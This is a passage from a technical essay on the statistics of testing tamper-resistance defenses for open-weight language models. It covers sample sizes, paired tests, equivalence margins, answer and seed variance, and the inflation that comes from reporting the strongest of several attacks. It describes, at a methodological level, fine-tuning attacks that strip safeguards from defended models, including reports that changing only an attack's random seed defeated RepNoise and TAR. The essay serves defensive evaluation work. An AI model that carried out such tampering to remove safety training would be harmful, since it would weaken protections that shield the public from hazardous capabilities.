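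$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Distinguishing 25% from 40% takes $(1.96\times0.662+0.84\times0.654)^2/0.0225$, or about 152 items per defense. *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design*, a tutorial from Sabr Research, tests the same formula by simulation for 85% against 87%. The formula gives 4,724 items per model, and the simulated power at that size was 80.2%.

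The two standard errors are usually close enough to treat as equal, which leads to a version that fits on the back of an envelope:

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\left[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{\delta^2}.$$

The formula gives about 150 items for each defense, or about 300 in all. With 50 items per defense, the power is only about 36%, and with 70 it is 47%. A smaller gap requires many more items because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Two defenses that differ by 5 points around a score of 30% would need about 1,320 items each.

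### What a set of a given size can detect

The number of items is often fixed before anyone plans a comparison. The tester can then turn the short formula around to find the minimum detectable difference:

$$\delta\approx2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For separate sets and scores near 30%, this gives the following, in percentage points:

| Items per defense | Minimum detectable difference | Smallest observed difference that is significant |
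|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26 | 18 |
| 70 | 22 | 15 |
| 100 | 18 | 13 |
| 200 | 13 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 4 |

With 50 items, a tester can reliably detect a difference such as 17% versus 43%, but not a much smaller one. Most of the sets in the gpt-oss tests fall between the first and fourth rows.

The last two columns are easy to confuse. Sabr Research calls the minimum detectable difference a benchmark's "resolution floor" and treats any reported gap below it as noise. That is too strict, because the minimum detectable difference is a true difference large enough that 80% of studies would detect it, and a smaller observed difference can still be significant. With 50 items per defense, for example, an observed difference of 20 points is significant even though it is below the 26 in the table. The minimum detectable difference is useful for deciding whether to run a study, but the tester should use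 the interval to interpret the results.

Scores near 50% vary the most, so the difference between two defenses must be slightly larger there for the same question set to detect it. Scores close to zero vary less but cause other problems, which the section on question difficulty covers.

### Asking both models the same questions

When two models answer separate question sets, much of the chance difference between their scores comes from one set happening to contain easier questions. If both models answer the same questions, an easy question tends to help both, and most of its effect cancels out in the difference between their scores. Miller calls this reduction in variance "free" because it requires a different analysis but no extra questions.

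In the running example, the results on a shared set might split up like this:

| | B's model right | B's model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A's model right | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| A's model wrong | 22.5% | 52.5% |

The rows and columns add up to the 25% and 40% that the example assumes. Only the discordant items, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong, are evidence for one defense over the other. Here they make up 30% of the set, and three out of four favor B's model.

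Let $b$ be the number of items that only B's model gets right and $c$ the number that only A's model gets right. The difference between the scores is then $(b-c)/n$. If the two defenses were equally good, each discordant item would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. It would add 1 to $b-c$ or subtract 1 from it, so $b-c$ would average zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}$. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, divides the first by the second:

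$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

The difference is significant at the 5% level if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The number of items needed follows by the same argument as before. Let $d$ be the share of discordant items. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{d/n}$ if the defenses are equally good and $\sqrt{(d-\delta^2)/n}$ if they differ by $\delta$, so

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d}+0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

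The running example needs 103 items if 30% are discordant and 68 if 20% are. Both defenses answer the same items, so a set of 103 requires 103 questions and 206 graded answers, compared with 304 questions and 304 graded answers for two separate sets of 152.

| Discordant items | Items needed for 25% against 40% | Minimum detectable difference on 70 items |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (answers unrelated) | 155 | 22 points |
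| 30% | 103 | 18 points |
| 24% | 82 | 16 points |
| 20% | 68 | 15 points |
| 15% (all favor B's model) | 50 | 13 points |

The top row shows that pairing doesn't help if the models' successes are unrelated. The bottom row is the best possible case, since two models whose scores are 15 points apart must get different results on at least 15% of the items.

The tester doesn't know the share of discordant items in advance but can estimate it from the results in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on benchmarks with right and wrong answers, including tests of coding and mathematics. On most of them, the variance of the paired difference was close to $p(1-p)$, which is the variance of one model's score alone and about half the variance with separate question sets. In the running example, this would make 21% to 26% of the items discordant,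 and the tester would need roughly 80 items in total. For HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired analysis and by 8 in a paired one.

The rule may not carry over to tampered models. Two defended versions of the same base model, retrained on the same text, may agree more often than the models in Wang's data, which would make pairing even more valuable. But if one defense mainly removes knowledge of one subject and the other removes knowledge of another, the models will fail on different items. A 30-item pilot would help only a little, because it would estimate a share of 24% to within about 15 percentage points either way. It seems sensible to plan for 30% and treat anything lower as a bonus.

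### Rubric scores and related questions

McNemar's test needs answers that are right or wrong. For partial credit, the tester subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item and uses the variance of these differences. When each model answers once, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

$$n=\frac{7.85\;\text{Var}(s_A-s_B)}{\delta^2}.$$

If the item-by-item differences between two defenses' scores have a standard deviation of 30 points (an invented figure), detecting an average difference of 15 points takes about 32 items. With right-or-wrong grading, if the defenses get different grades on 24% of items, the standard deviation would be about 47 points, and detecting the same average difference would take more than twice as many items.

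Miller uses his formula to argue that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, because detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. He assumes that both models' item scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Under these assumptions, each score has a variance of 1/12, and so does the paired difference, but he seems to have mistakenly used 1/9 for the difference. Using 1/12 gives 727 questions. His example also scores the probability a model assigns to the right answer, which removes the randomness of generating text. With one generated answer per question, marked right or wrong, the same assumptions lead to about 3,600 questions. His advice to build large benchmarks still holds, but a 70-item hazard set graded this way is even further from being able to detect a 3-point difference than it would be if 969 questions were enough.

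If questions are related, the tester multiplies these counts by the design effect from the previous section, calculated from the correlation between the item-by-item differences. This correlation may well be lower than the correlation between a single model's scores, since if both models answer all three questions about a protocol incorrectly, all three differences are zero. A design effect of 2 would raise the 103 items in the example to 206.

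### When only a few items are discordant

The $z$ formula is an approximation that becomes less reliable when there are few discordant items, and a set of 50 items may contain only 10 or 15. The exact version of McNemar's test instead treats each discordant item as a fair coin toss under the null hypothesis. If all $m$ discordant items favor the same model, the two-sided p-value is $2\times(1/2)^m$. This is 0.0625 for five items and 0.031 for six, so the exact test needs at least six discordant items to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

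A count can't land exactly on the 5% threshold, which makes the exact test stricter than intended. The mid-p version corrects for this by counting only half the probability of the observed result. When all $m$ discordant items are on one side, the mid-p value is $(1/2)^m$, so five items are enough to get below 5%.

If any discordant items favor the trailing defense, the required lead is larger. On a shared set of 50 questions, an observed difference must therefore be at least 12 points to be significant by the exact test, or at least 10 points by the mid-p version.

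The choice between the two versions can decide whether a difference is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that on 50 items, B's model alone gets 11 right and A's model alone gets 3 right, a difference of 16 points. The exact p-value is 0.057 and the mid-p value is 0.035. A tester who tries both and reports the smaller p-value is no longer running a 5% test, so testers should specify the version in the plan before anyone grades an answer.

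Arawjo recommends mid-p for right-or-wrong data. In his simulations of small question sets, the exact test found a real difference 28.4% of the time and mid-p 33.2%. When there was no difference, they gave false alarms 1.0% and 1.9% of the time, well below the permitted 5%. For the running example with 68 items and 20% discordant, summing the binomial probabilities gives a power of about 78% for the exact test and 84% for mid-p. There is little reason to use the exact test unless a reader insists on its guarantee that the false alarm rate won't exceed 5%.

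### Intervals for the difference

A p-value doesn't show how large the difference could be. The Bonett-Price interval adds one imaginary item to each of the two discordant counts before applying the textbook formula:

$$(\tilde b-\tilde c)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde b+\tilde c-(\tilde b-\tilde c)^2}{n+2}}, \qquad \tilde b=\frac{b+1}{n+2},\quad \tilde c=\frac{c+1}{n+2}.$$

For the split of 11 and 3 on 50 items, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the defenses runs from 0.9 to 29.9 percentage points. The defenses probably differ, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

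Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval instead. Their method treats the two true scores and the correlation between the models' answers as unknowns. The priors are uniform for the true scores and favor positive values for the correlation. The program draws 10,000 combinations from these priors, weights each by how well it predicts the observed answers, and computes the interval from the weighted draws. In their simulations, the Bayesian methods had close to the intended coverage on small sets, while all the non-Bayesian methods they tried fell well short.

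Arawjo tested this Bayesian interval against Bonett-Price and came down on the other side:

| | Bonett-Price | Bayesian paired |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Worst coverage in any scenario | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| False alarms when the models are equal | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Real differences found | 20.4% | 24.4% |

The two sets of simulations conflict less than the recommendations do. The non-Bayesian methods that failed in Bowyer and colleagues' study were weaker than Bonett-Price, which they did not include. They also drew the true scores and the correlation from the same distributions that their Bayesian interval assumes. A Bayesian 95% interval must contain the true value 95% of the time when averaged over its own prior, so good average coverage was almost guaranteed. In their checks with mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals generally covered the truth at least as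 often as the textbook ones.

Arawjo instead chose fixed scenarios, some of them deliberately difficult, and looked at the worst one. In several scenarios, nearly all the discordant items favor the same model. Two similar defenses are unlikely to produce this pattern, but a tester would hope to see it when comparing a defended model with an undefended one, so worst-case coverage matters here.

Still, his evidence for Bonett-Price is thin. He simulated only 300 data sets per scenario, so a coverage figure near 90% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the gap between 91.7% and 89.0% could be chance. Both methods kept false alarms far below 5%. The Bayesian interval found more of the real differences, which is useful when questions are scarce, but Arawjo reports that it deteriorates beyond about 125 items, possibly because fewer of the 10,000 random draws fit the data as the set grows.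 Bonett-Price is probably the better default because it needs only a calculator and no prior, though the Bayesian interval is also a reasonable choice for a tester with 50 items. The basic bootstrap is no safer here than for single scores, with an average coverage of 78.1%.

For separate sets, Bowyer and colleagues offer a simpler Bayesian calculation that draws each model's true score from its own Beta posterior and subtracts. If A's model gets 12 of 50 right and B's gets 20 of another 50, the calculation gives a probability of about 96% that B's model has the higher true score. The ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the same data. With a uniform prior, the probability is roughly one minus half the p-value, so the 96% is no stronger as evidence, even though it sounds far more convincing.

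### "No difference detected" and "equivalent"

Suppose each model gets its own set of 50 questions and answers 15 correctly. The observed difference is zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −18 to +18 points. The result is compatible with defense A's 15-point advantage in the running example, and with an equally large advantage for B. Sabr Research says that when a difference is too small for a benchmark to detect, the correct conclusion is that the benchmark can't separate the models, not that they are equal.

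The number of questions matters when a developer wants to replace an expensive defense with a cheaper one. A small study is likely to find no significant difference whether or not the two defenses differ, so a developer who treats that result as proof that they work equally well has an incentive to run small studies.

An equivalence test treats two defenses as different unless the data show that they are about equally good. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not affect the decision. The tester then has to reject two hypotheses, each at the 5% level: that A is worse than B by at least the margin, and that B is worse than A by at least the margin. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

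If the true difference is zero and the margin is $\Delta$, the number of items per defense on separate sets is

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\times2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}.$$

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% level. The study can fail at either end of the interval, so 80% power allows a 10% chance of failure at each end, which gives the 1.282. Near a score of 30%, a margin of 10 points takes about 360 items per defense, and a margin of 5 points takes about 1,440. Testing both defenses on the same items again lowers these counts, to about 172 for the 10-point margin and about 685 for the 5-point margin when 20% of the items are discordant.

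A developer who only wants to show that the cheaper defense isn't worse can run just one of the two tests. With rates near 30% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that test takes about 260 items per defense if the defenses are equally good and each is tested on a separate set. Whether the developer runs one test or both, most current hazard sets are too small to support the claim.

The tester has to choose the margin by judgment, because statistics can't determine it. Ten points might be acceptable when both models score around 30%, but if the score under the current defense is 5%, the same margin would allow the replacement's score to triple to 15%. The tester also has to set the margin before seeing the results, because afterward they could always pick one wide enough to contain the interval.

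### Comparing several defenses

Six defenses make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the tester compared every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54% if the comparisons were independent. The pairs overlap, which lowers the chance, but it remains far above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each pair needs a p-value of 0.0033 or lower. This replaces 1.96 with 2.94 in the sample-size formula, which raises the number of items by about 80%. The running example then needs 277 items per defense on separate sets, or 124 shared items if 20% are discordant.

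Several other corrections also limit the chance of any false alarm and reject at least as often as Bonferroni in practice:

- Holm's method sorts the p-values and divides 5% by 15 for the smallest, by 14 for the next, and so on until one fails.
- Shaffer's method also uses logic. If one pair of defenses truly differs, the other 14 pairs can't all be equal. At most ten can be, which happens when five defenses are the same and one stands apart. The second-smallest p-value therefore only has to be below 5% divided by 10.
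- The Romano-Wolf method resamples the data to measure how strongly the comparisons depend on each other, and corrects less when they overlap more.

Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for sets of at least 30 items. If any model has fewer than five correct or fewer than five incorrect answers, he recommends Shaffer's method instead, because Romano-Wolf can then give too many false alarms. A strong defense could easily cause this, for example by holding a model to three correct answers out of 50. For intervals, he recommends the Šidák correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni.

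The gains are modest. In Arawjo's simulations with right-or-wrong data, the chance of showing that the best option differed from every other one was 21.0% with Bonferroni, 21.9% with Holm, and 22.8% with either Shaffer or Romano-Wolf. Making fewer comparisons helps more. If the tester decides beforehand to compare each of the six defenses only with the undefended model, even Bonferroni raises the number of items needed by only about 54%. The tester then can't rank the defenses against each other, but a set of 70 items could rarely support such a ranking anyway.

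### Why weak studies exaggerate

Low power also makes significant results overstate the difference between defenses. In the running example with 50 items per defense on separate sets, the true difference is 15 points, but the observed difference has to exceed about 18 points to be significant. Every significant result in the right direction is therefore an overestimate, and these results average about 25 points. With 152 items per defense, the average significant result is about 17 points, which is close to the true difference.

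The exaggeration is worse for small differences. Suppose the true scores are 27.5% and 32.5%. With 50 items per defense, only about 8% of studies find a significant difference. About one in 14 of those significant results favors the wrong defense. The rest show an average difference of 22 points, more than four times the true difference of 5 points.

Card and colleagues argued in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) that language research had largely ignored the problem of low statistical power. According to Sabr Research, their example was a typical machine-translation test set of 2,000 sentences, which had only about 75% power to detect a one-point difference in BLEU, a common measure of translation quality. Hazard sets are far smaller, but the differences that matter for a defense are presumably larger.

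If laboratories publish mainly their significant results, readers will see a series of defenses that each appear to beat the last by 20 or 25 points, even if the real improvements are much smaller. Publishing every comparison with its interval, whether or not it is significant, would remove much of this bias. A developer who picks a defense because of one significant result on 50 questions should expect the advantage to shrink on the next set.

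## How many answers per question and how many attack runs

In the comparisons so far, each defense had one tampered model, and that model answered each item once. A tester who can't get more items can ask the same items again or repeat the attack with a new random seed. Repeated answers and repeated attacks reduce different parts of the uncertainty, and neither makes up for a small number of items.

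### Variance between items and between answers

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a tampered model can get an item right once and wrong the next time. Let $x$ be the probability that it answers a particular item correctly. This probability differs from item to item, and its variance across all the items the experts might have written is the item variance. On any one item, a right-or-wrong score has variance $x(1-x)$, and the average of this over the items is the answer variance. If the tester asks each of $n$ items $K$ times and averages all the results, the variance of the score is

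$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x)+\frac{\text{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right),$$

where E stands for the average over items. More answers shrink only the second term, while more items shrink both. With one answer per item, the two terms in the parentheses add up to $p(1-p)$, so the intervals in the earlier sections already include both kinds of chance.

Miller works out a case in which difficulty is evenly spread, so that every value of $x$ from 0 to 1 is equally common. The average of $x$ is then 1/2 and the average of $x^2$ is 1/3. The item variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the answer variance is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Dividing the variance with $K$ answers by the variance with one answer gives

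$$\frac{1/12+1/(6K)}{1/4}=\frac{1+2/K}{3}.$$

Compared with one answer per item, two answers cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance between items remains. Repeating 50 items any number of times therefore can't give a more precise estimate than asking 150 items once each.

The limit depends on the item variance as a share of the total variance, so it changes with the spread of difficulty. The table gives the remaining variance as a percentage of the variance with one answer per item.

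| Answers per item | Item share 1/3 (even spread) | Item share 1/2 | Item share 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 67 | 75 | 90 |
| 4 | 50 | 63 | 85 |
| 10 | 40 | 55 | 82 |
| No limit | 33 | 50 | 80 |

An even spread implies an average score of 50%, which is higher than many defended models will reach. A tampered model that scores 30% might get the same 30% of items right every time, in which case asking again adds no information. Or it might have a 30% chance on every item, and then a second answer to the same item adds as much information as an answer to a new one.

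A pilot can show roughly where a model lies between these extremes. Two answers to the same item get different grades with probability $2x(1-x)$, so the answer variance is half the share of items on which they disagree. Suppose a model scores 30% and its two answers disagree on 14% of the items (invented figures). The answer variance is then 0.07 of a total variance of 0.21, so even unlimited repetition would reduce the variance by only a third. With 50 items, the 14% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, which still rules out an even spread, because that would imply disagreement on a third of the items.

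### Pooled answers and lower temperatures

If a tampered model answers 50 items ten times each and scores 30%, the correct 95% margin is 8 points either way when a third of the variance comes from differences between items. Treating the 500 grades as independent gives a margin of only 4 points, and an interval that narrow contains the true score about 67% of the time. With 100 answers per item, the correct margin is still above 7 points, while the margin that assumes independence falls to 1.3.

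The error is worst when the model gets everything wrong. The one-sided bound for 0 of 50 was about 6%, and treating ten rounds of wrong answers as 500 separate items would lower it to 0.6%. But suppose the model reliably answers 5% of the items that the experts might have written and always fails the rest. About 8% of the time, a set of 50 would include none of the items it can answer, and the model would get everything wrong in all ten rounds. Without an assumption about how the model's chance of answering correctly varies between items, the repeated answers don't justify a bound below 6%.

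Repeated answers to one question form a cluster, like the three questions on one laboratory protocol. The simplest correct method is to average the scores of the answers to each question and treat the $n$ averages as partial-credit scores. To compare two defenses, the tester subtracts one model's average from the other's on each question and bases the test on the variance of these differences instead of using McNemar's test.

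A related mistake is to run the whole set several times and report the spread of the total scores as the uncertainty. All the runs use the same items, so the spread measures only the answer variance. Wang makes this objection to the published intervals for Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents at the command line.

Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, doesn't avoid this problem. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable word, so repeated answers are nearly identical and the answer variance almost disappears, but the item variance can grow. Miller shows this with a true/false test in which the chances of success are evenly spread from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always succeeds on items whose chance was above one half and always fails on those below it. The item variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which is as large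 as the original total, and the tester can no longer reduce any of it by repeating the questions.

Setting the temperature to zero can also shift the score. In Miller's second example, the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions, and the score rises from 67% to 75%. A test of a defense is closer to the reverse case, where the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 2/3 and the score falls from 33% to 25%. The defense then looks better although the model hasn't changed. Open-ended questions may behave differently from true/false ones, because a correct answer with a 30% chance may still be the most probable answer. But an attacker can set any temperature and ask as often as they like, so they can still get correct answers from a model that is right one time in five, and a test at temperature zero may miss this.

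Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of whether models understand computer code, fit Miller's argument. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise came from variation among answers to the same question, while at 0.2 most of it came from differences between questions. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

### Answer noise in paired comparisons

Asking both models the same items cancels much of the item variance, but not the answer variance, since each model generates its answers independently. For one answer per item, the variance of the difference on an item is

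$$\text{Var}(x_A-x_B)+\text{E}[x_A(1-x_A)]+\text{E}[x_B(1-x_B)].$$

If the two models have similar chances on each item, the first term is small, and repeated answers can remove most of the remaining noise.

Wang tested how often this happens. He collected item-by-item results for many models on public benchmarks, including about 1,000 answers per model to each question of MATH500, a set of math problems. For every pair of models with broadly similar scores, he split the variance of the difference in their scores into a part due to items and a part due to answers. At the usual temperatures of 0.7 to 1, the answer noise was typically larger than the item noise. On MATH500, the standard error due to items was usually less than half that due to answers.

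Repeated answers can help a lot. On HumanEval, a paired analysis needs a difference of about 8 points with one answer per question. Wang estimates that 2 to 4 points would do with enough repeated answers. Of the comparisons he made, the standard error due to items was smallest relative to that due to answers when he compared two training runs that started from the same model, on 500 software repair tasks. It was about a sixth as large, so averaging 36 answers per task would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer. In the data he had, averaging the results of five successive training checkpoints raised the $z$ value of the difference from 1.7 to 3.5.

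Two defended versions of one base model resemble that last pair, so a tester who compares two mild defenses might see a similar benefit. But there is reason to doubt that the benefit would carry over to hazard sets in general. Wang suggests that the item noise cancels because most language models learn from similar data in similar ways. A defense that removes documents on one subject deliberately changes the training data. The undefended model may then be nearly certain to succeed on items where the defended one is nearly certain to fail, in which case the item noise would stay large.

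How much a model's answers vary probably also depends on the kind of question. A long chain of reasoning can go wrong at many points, while a question that depends on one obscure fact may get the same wrong answer every time. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and he did not adjust for related questions, so his results provide little evidence about rubric scores or several items on one protocol.

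The running example from the previous section needs about 100 shared items when 30% are discordant. If each model answers every item five times, the number needed depends on how much of the variance of the difference comes from variation between answers to the same item. If that share is two thirds, about 45 items are enough. If it is only a fifth, the tester still needs about 81. Five answers also mean five times as much grading per item, which a later section compares with the work of writing new items.

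A tester can use the pilot with two answers per item to find out which case applies, but only with the item-by-item grades. In a simulated example with 100 items and five answers each, Wang estimated the answer noise first from the five total scores and then from the disagreements within each item. The variance of the first estimate was about 500 times larger. The second method works because the randomness in the model's answers is independent from one item to the next. Randomness in training, by contrast, changes the weights and can affect many items at once.

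### The attack run as a source of chance

Fine-tuning shuffles its training data and often starts the add-on matrices at random values. Two attack runs with identical settings therefore produce different tampered models, sometimes with very different scores.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that changing only the random seed of an attack could be enough to make either of two early defenses, RepNoise and TAR, fail. RepNoise pushes a model's internal processing of harmful text toward random noise, and TAR trains the model against simulated attacks. The RepNoise paper had reported that its model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Its code did not shuffle the data and always picked the most probable next word, so repeating the evaluation would have given the same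 result every time. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code, data and settings but turned shuffling on, and ran the attack five times with different seeds. They published the average and the full range of the five runs for both the defended and the undefended model.

The MIT master's thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* also reports that one attack succeeded from some starting values and failed from others.

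The RepNoise tests measured harmful behavior. I expect a model's knowledge to vary less between runs than its willingness to answer, because the attack has to teach the knowledge or bring it back piece by piece. But Qi and colleagues tested TAR on the knowledge questions of WMDP and found that changing the seed could defeat it there too, so a hazard set needs its own measurements. Wang's comparisons of models that differ only in their training seed give mixed evidence. On one question-answering test, such pairs differed significantly more often than chance in the items and answers would explain, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they did so less often.

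#### Why more answers don't replace more runs

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, analyze a similar problem. Unlearning methods try to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, and researchers often repeat the removal several times on one starting model. Lanyon and colleagues show that these repeats can't make up for having only one starting model. The same algebra applies to answers from one tampered model. With $R$ attack runs and $K$ passes through the same items for each tampered model, the variance of the average score is

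$$\frac{1}{R}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{run}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{K}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the variance between attack runs and $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}$ is the variance between passes by one tampered model. Raising $K$ leaves the first term untouched. The choice of items adds a further term, which a later section includes when it divides up a budget.

Suppose the standard deviation between attack runs is 10 points (an invented figure). With 50 items, a score near 30% and two thirds of the variance coming from answers, the standard deviation between passes through the set is about 5.3 points. If one tampered model answers the whole set 100 times, the standard error for the defense is 10.0 points. With five tampered models that each answer it once, the standard error falls to 5.1 points, and there are 250 answers to grade instead of 5,000.

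Lanyon and colleagues measured the two variances mainly on image classifiers, with 75 starting models and ten repeated removals for each. For most methods, results varied more between starting models than between repeats. One method involves no randomness, so all ten repeats gave identical results, but accuracy on the material it was meant to forget had a standard deviation of roughly 21 points across starting models. A tester who looked only at the repeats would have reported no uncertainty. The original RepNoise evaluation had the same weakness.

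With only a few runs, the tester also has to estimate the spread between them from very little data. The multiplier in the 95% interval is then much larger than 1.96. If the observed standard deviation between runs is 10 points, the margin around the average is:

| Attack runs | Multiplier | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 90 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 25 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 12 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 7 |

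With this method, two runs give almost no information about the average, and three give little. A tester who already has a good estimate of the spread from similar attacks can use a smaller multiplier, but borrowing that estimate from a different defense is risky. In experiments by Lanyon and colleagues, the spread between starting models was close to zero for some removal methods and about 21 points for another.

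Part of the observed spread between runs is answer noise. If five runs on the same 50 items have a standard deviation of 8 points and the answer noise is 5.3 points, differences between the tampered models account for a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{8^2-5.3^2}=6$ points. Collecting a second answer per item helps separate the two sources of spread, because it provides an estimate of the answer noise.

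The average over runs is also sometimes the wrong target, because an attacker whose first run fails can change the seed and try again. Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety from worst-case security, in which a defense fails if any attacker can break it. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five on average, a tester who makes three runs will see them all fail about half the time, and one who makes five will see them all fail about a third of the time. The tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Five failures in five runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

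### Reporting the strongest attack

An attacker will use whichever attack works best, so testers often try several and report the highest recovered score. This is sensible in principle, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

Suppose each of nine attacks would produce a model with a true score of 30%. On 50 items, each observed score has a standard error of 6.5 points. The largest of nine independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.485 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest observed score will on average be about 10 points too high. The tester would report about 40% for a defense that holds every attack to 30%.

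All nine tampered models usually answer the same items, so their errors are correlated. If the set is easy, all nine scores rise together, which doesn't change which one is highest. With a correlation of 0.5, half of each score's variance is shared. Only the other half contributes to the excess, which is then $1.485\times6.5\times\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 7 points. The shared error remains, but it is as likely to lower the reported score as to raise it.

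The excess grows slowly with the number of attempts. For 40 equally good attempts, it is about 14 points if the errors are independent and about 10 if they have a correlation of 0.5. Searches of this size are now normal. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models against nine attacks and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. From each search, it kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. It then reported both the worst case over all nine attacks and the average over the malicious ones. Selection inflates the average too, because every number in it is the highest from a search.

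The check on lost ability is noisy too. Hossain and colleagues measured ability on 560 questions, where a score of 45% has a standard error of about 2 points. A 10% loss is only 4.5 points, so some settings will pass or fail by luck. The study's harmfulness scores allow partial credit, and such scores usually vary less than right-or-wrong ones, so the excess is probably smaller than in the 50-item example.

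Testers can also introduce selection bias unintentionally by taking the highest score from several checkpoints in one run. *RepSelect* (2026), a paper on a method for removing knowledge from models, reports the worst value over ten passes through the attacker's training data. Successive checkpoints have very similar scores, so this inflates the result less than taking the highest of ten independent scores would. On 50 items, with ten equally good checkpoints and a correlation of 0.8 between their scores, the inflation would be about 4 or 5 points.

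There is little excess if one attack is much stronger than the others, because it will win almost regardless of luck. The nine equally good attacks are close to the worst case. Some luck also brings the attacker a real gain, since a lucky seed can produce a tampered model that has more knowledge, and the attacker keeps that model. Lucky draws of items or answers bring no such gain.

#### When the excess cancels

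The excess may cancel when two defenses are compared. Both reported scores are too high by about the same amount if the tester tries the same number of attacks on each defense, uses the same number of items and answers, and finds a similar pattern of attack strengths, and if both scores are in a similar range.

The excess from reporting the highest score among several attacks doesn't cancel in a comparison if a developer runs nine attacks on a rival's defense and only three on their own. With equally effective attacks and independent errors, the excess on 50 items is about 10 points for the rival and 5 or 6 for the developer, so two equal defenses appear to differ by 4 points. The excess also differs when the true scores are far apart. Near a true score of 5%, the standard error is only about 3 points and the excess from nine attacks is roughly 5, so true scores of 5% and 30% look like 10%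 and 40%, which widens the gap from 25 points to 30. The same problem arises if nine attacks work about equally well on one model but a single attack stands out on the other, because only the first score then has a large excess. When a tester compares one defense with a fixed limit, such as a promise to keep the recovered score below 35%, the full excess remains.

#### Choosing on some items and scoring on others

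The remedy is to pick the strongest attack on one group of items and report its score on another. In the example with nine equal attacks, the winner on the first group wins by luck, and it averages 30% on the second group, which is its true success rate. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports both kinds of figure for one defended model. The success rate was 73% when the best of 96 settings counted for each prompt, and 58% for a single setting chosen on separate prompts. Part of that gap is the real advantage of having 96 tries.

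Splitting a small set makes the score less precise. With 70 items, the tester would choose on 35 and score on the other 35, which at a rate of 30% raises the standard error from 5.5 points to 7.7. The tester can recover much of the lost precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two results. Related items, such as all the questions on one protocol, have to stay in the same half.

The attack chosen using thirty-five items may not be the strongest, and its true score can't exceed that of the strongest attack. The split therefore tends to understate the worst case, while the simple maximum overstates it. I think it's most useful to report both figures and the number of attacks tried.

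A tester could instead use a public multiple-choice set such as WMDP, which costs almost nothing to grade, to choose the attack, and save the whole private set for scoring. The attack that best restores a model's ability to recognize correct answers may not be the one that best restores its ability to produce them, so carrying the top two or three attacks forward would be safer. If the claim is about the attack in general rather than one tampered model, the tester should also repeat the chosen attack with new seeds before scoring it.

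### Training steps until recovery

Some studies report how long a defense lasts instead of a score after a fixed attack. They fine-tune the model, test it at intervals and record the number of steps at which its score first crosses a threshold. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), another study of knowledge removal, shows why speed is worth measuring, since with enough training the knowledge eventually came back under every method it tested. The speed of recovery also depends on the attack's settings. There was hardly any recovery at the lowest learning rate in the same study, so a number of steps means little unless the settings are reported with it.

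A count of steps looks exact, but it inherits the noise of the scores. Suppose a model's true score climbs steadily from 10% to 40% over 3,000 steps, or one point per 100 steps (an invented curve). It reaches a threshold of 30% at step 2,000. On 50 items, the score at that moment has a standard error of 6.5 points, and an error of one point in the score moves the crossing by 100 steps. The standard error of the recovery time is therefore about 650 steps, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 700 to 3,300. In general,

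$$\text{error in steps}\approx\frac{\text{error in score}}{\text{points gained per step}}.$$

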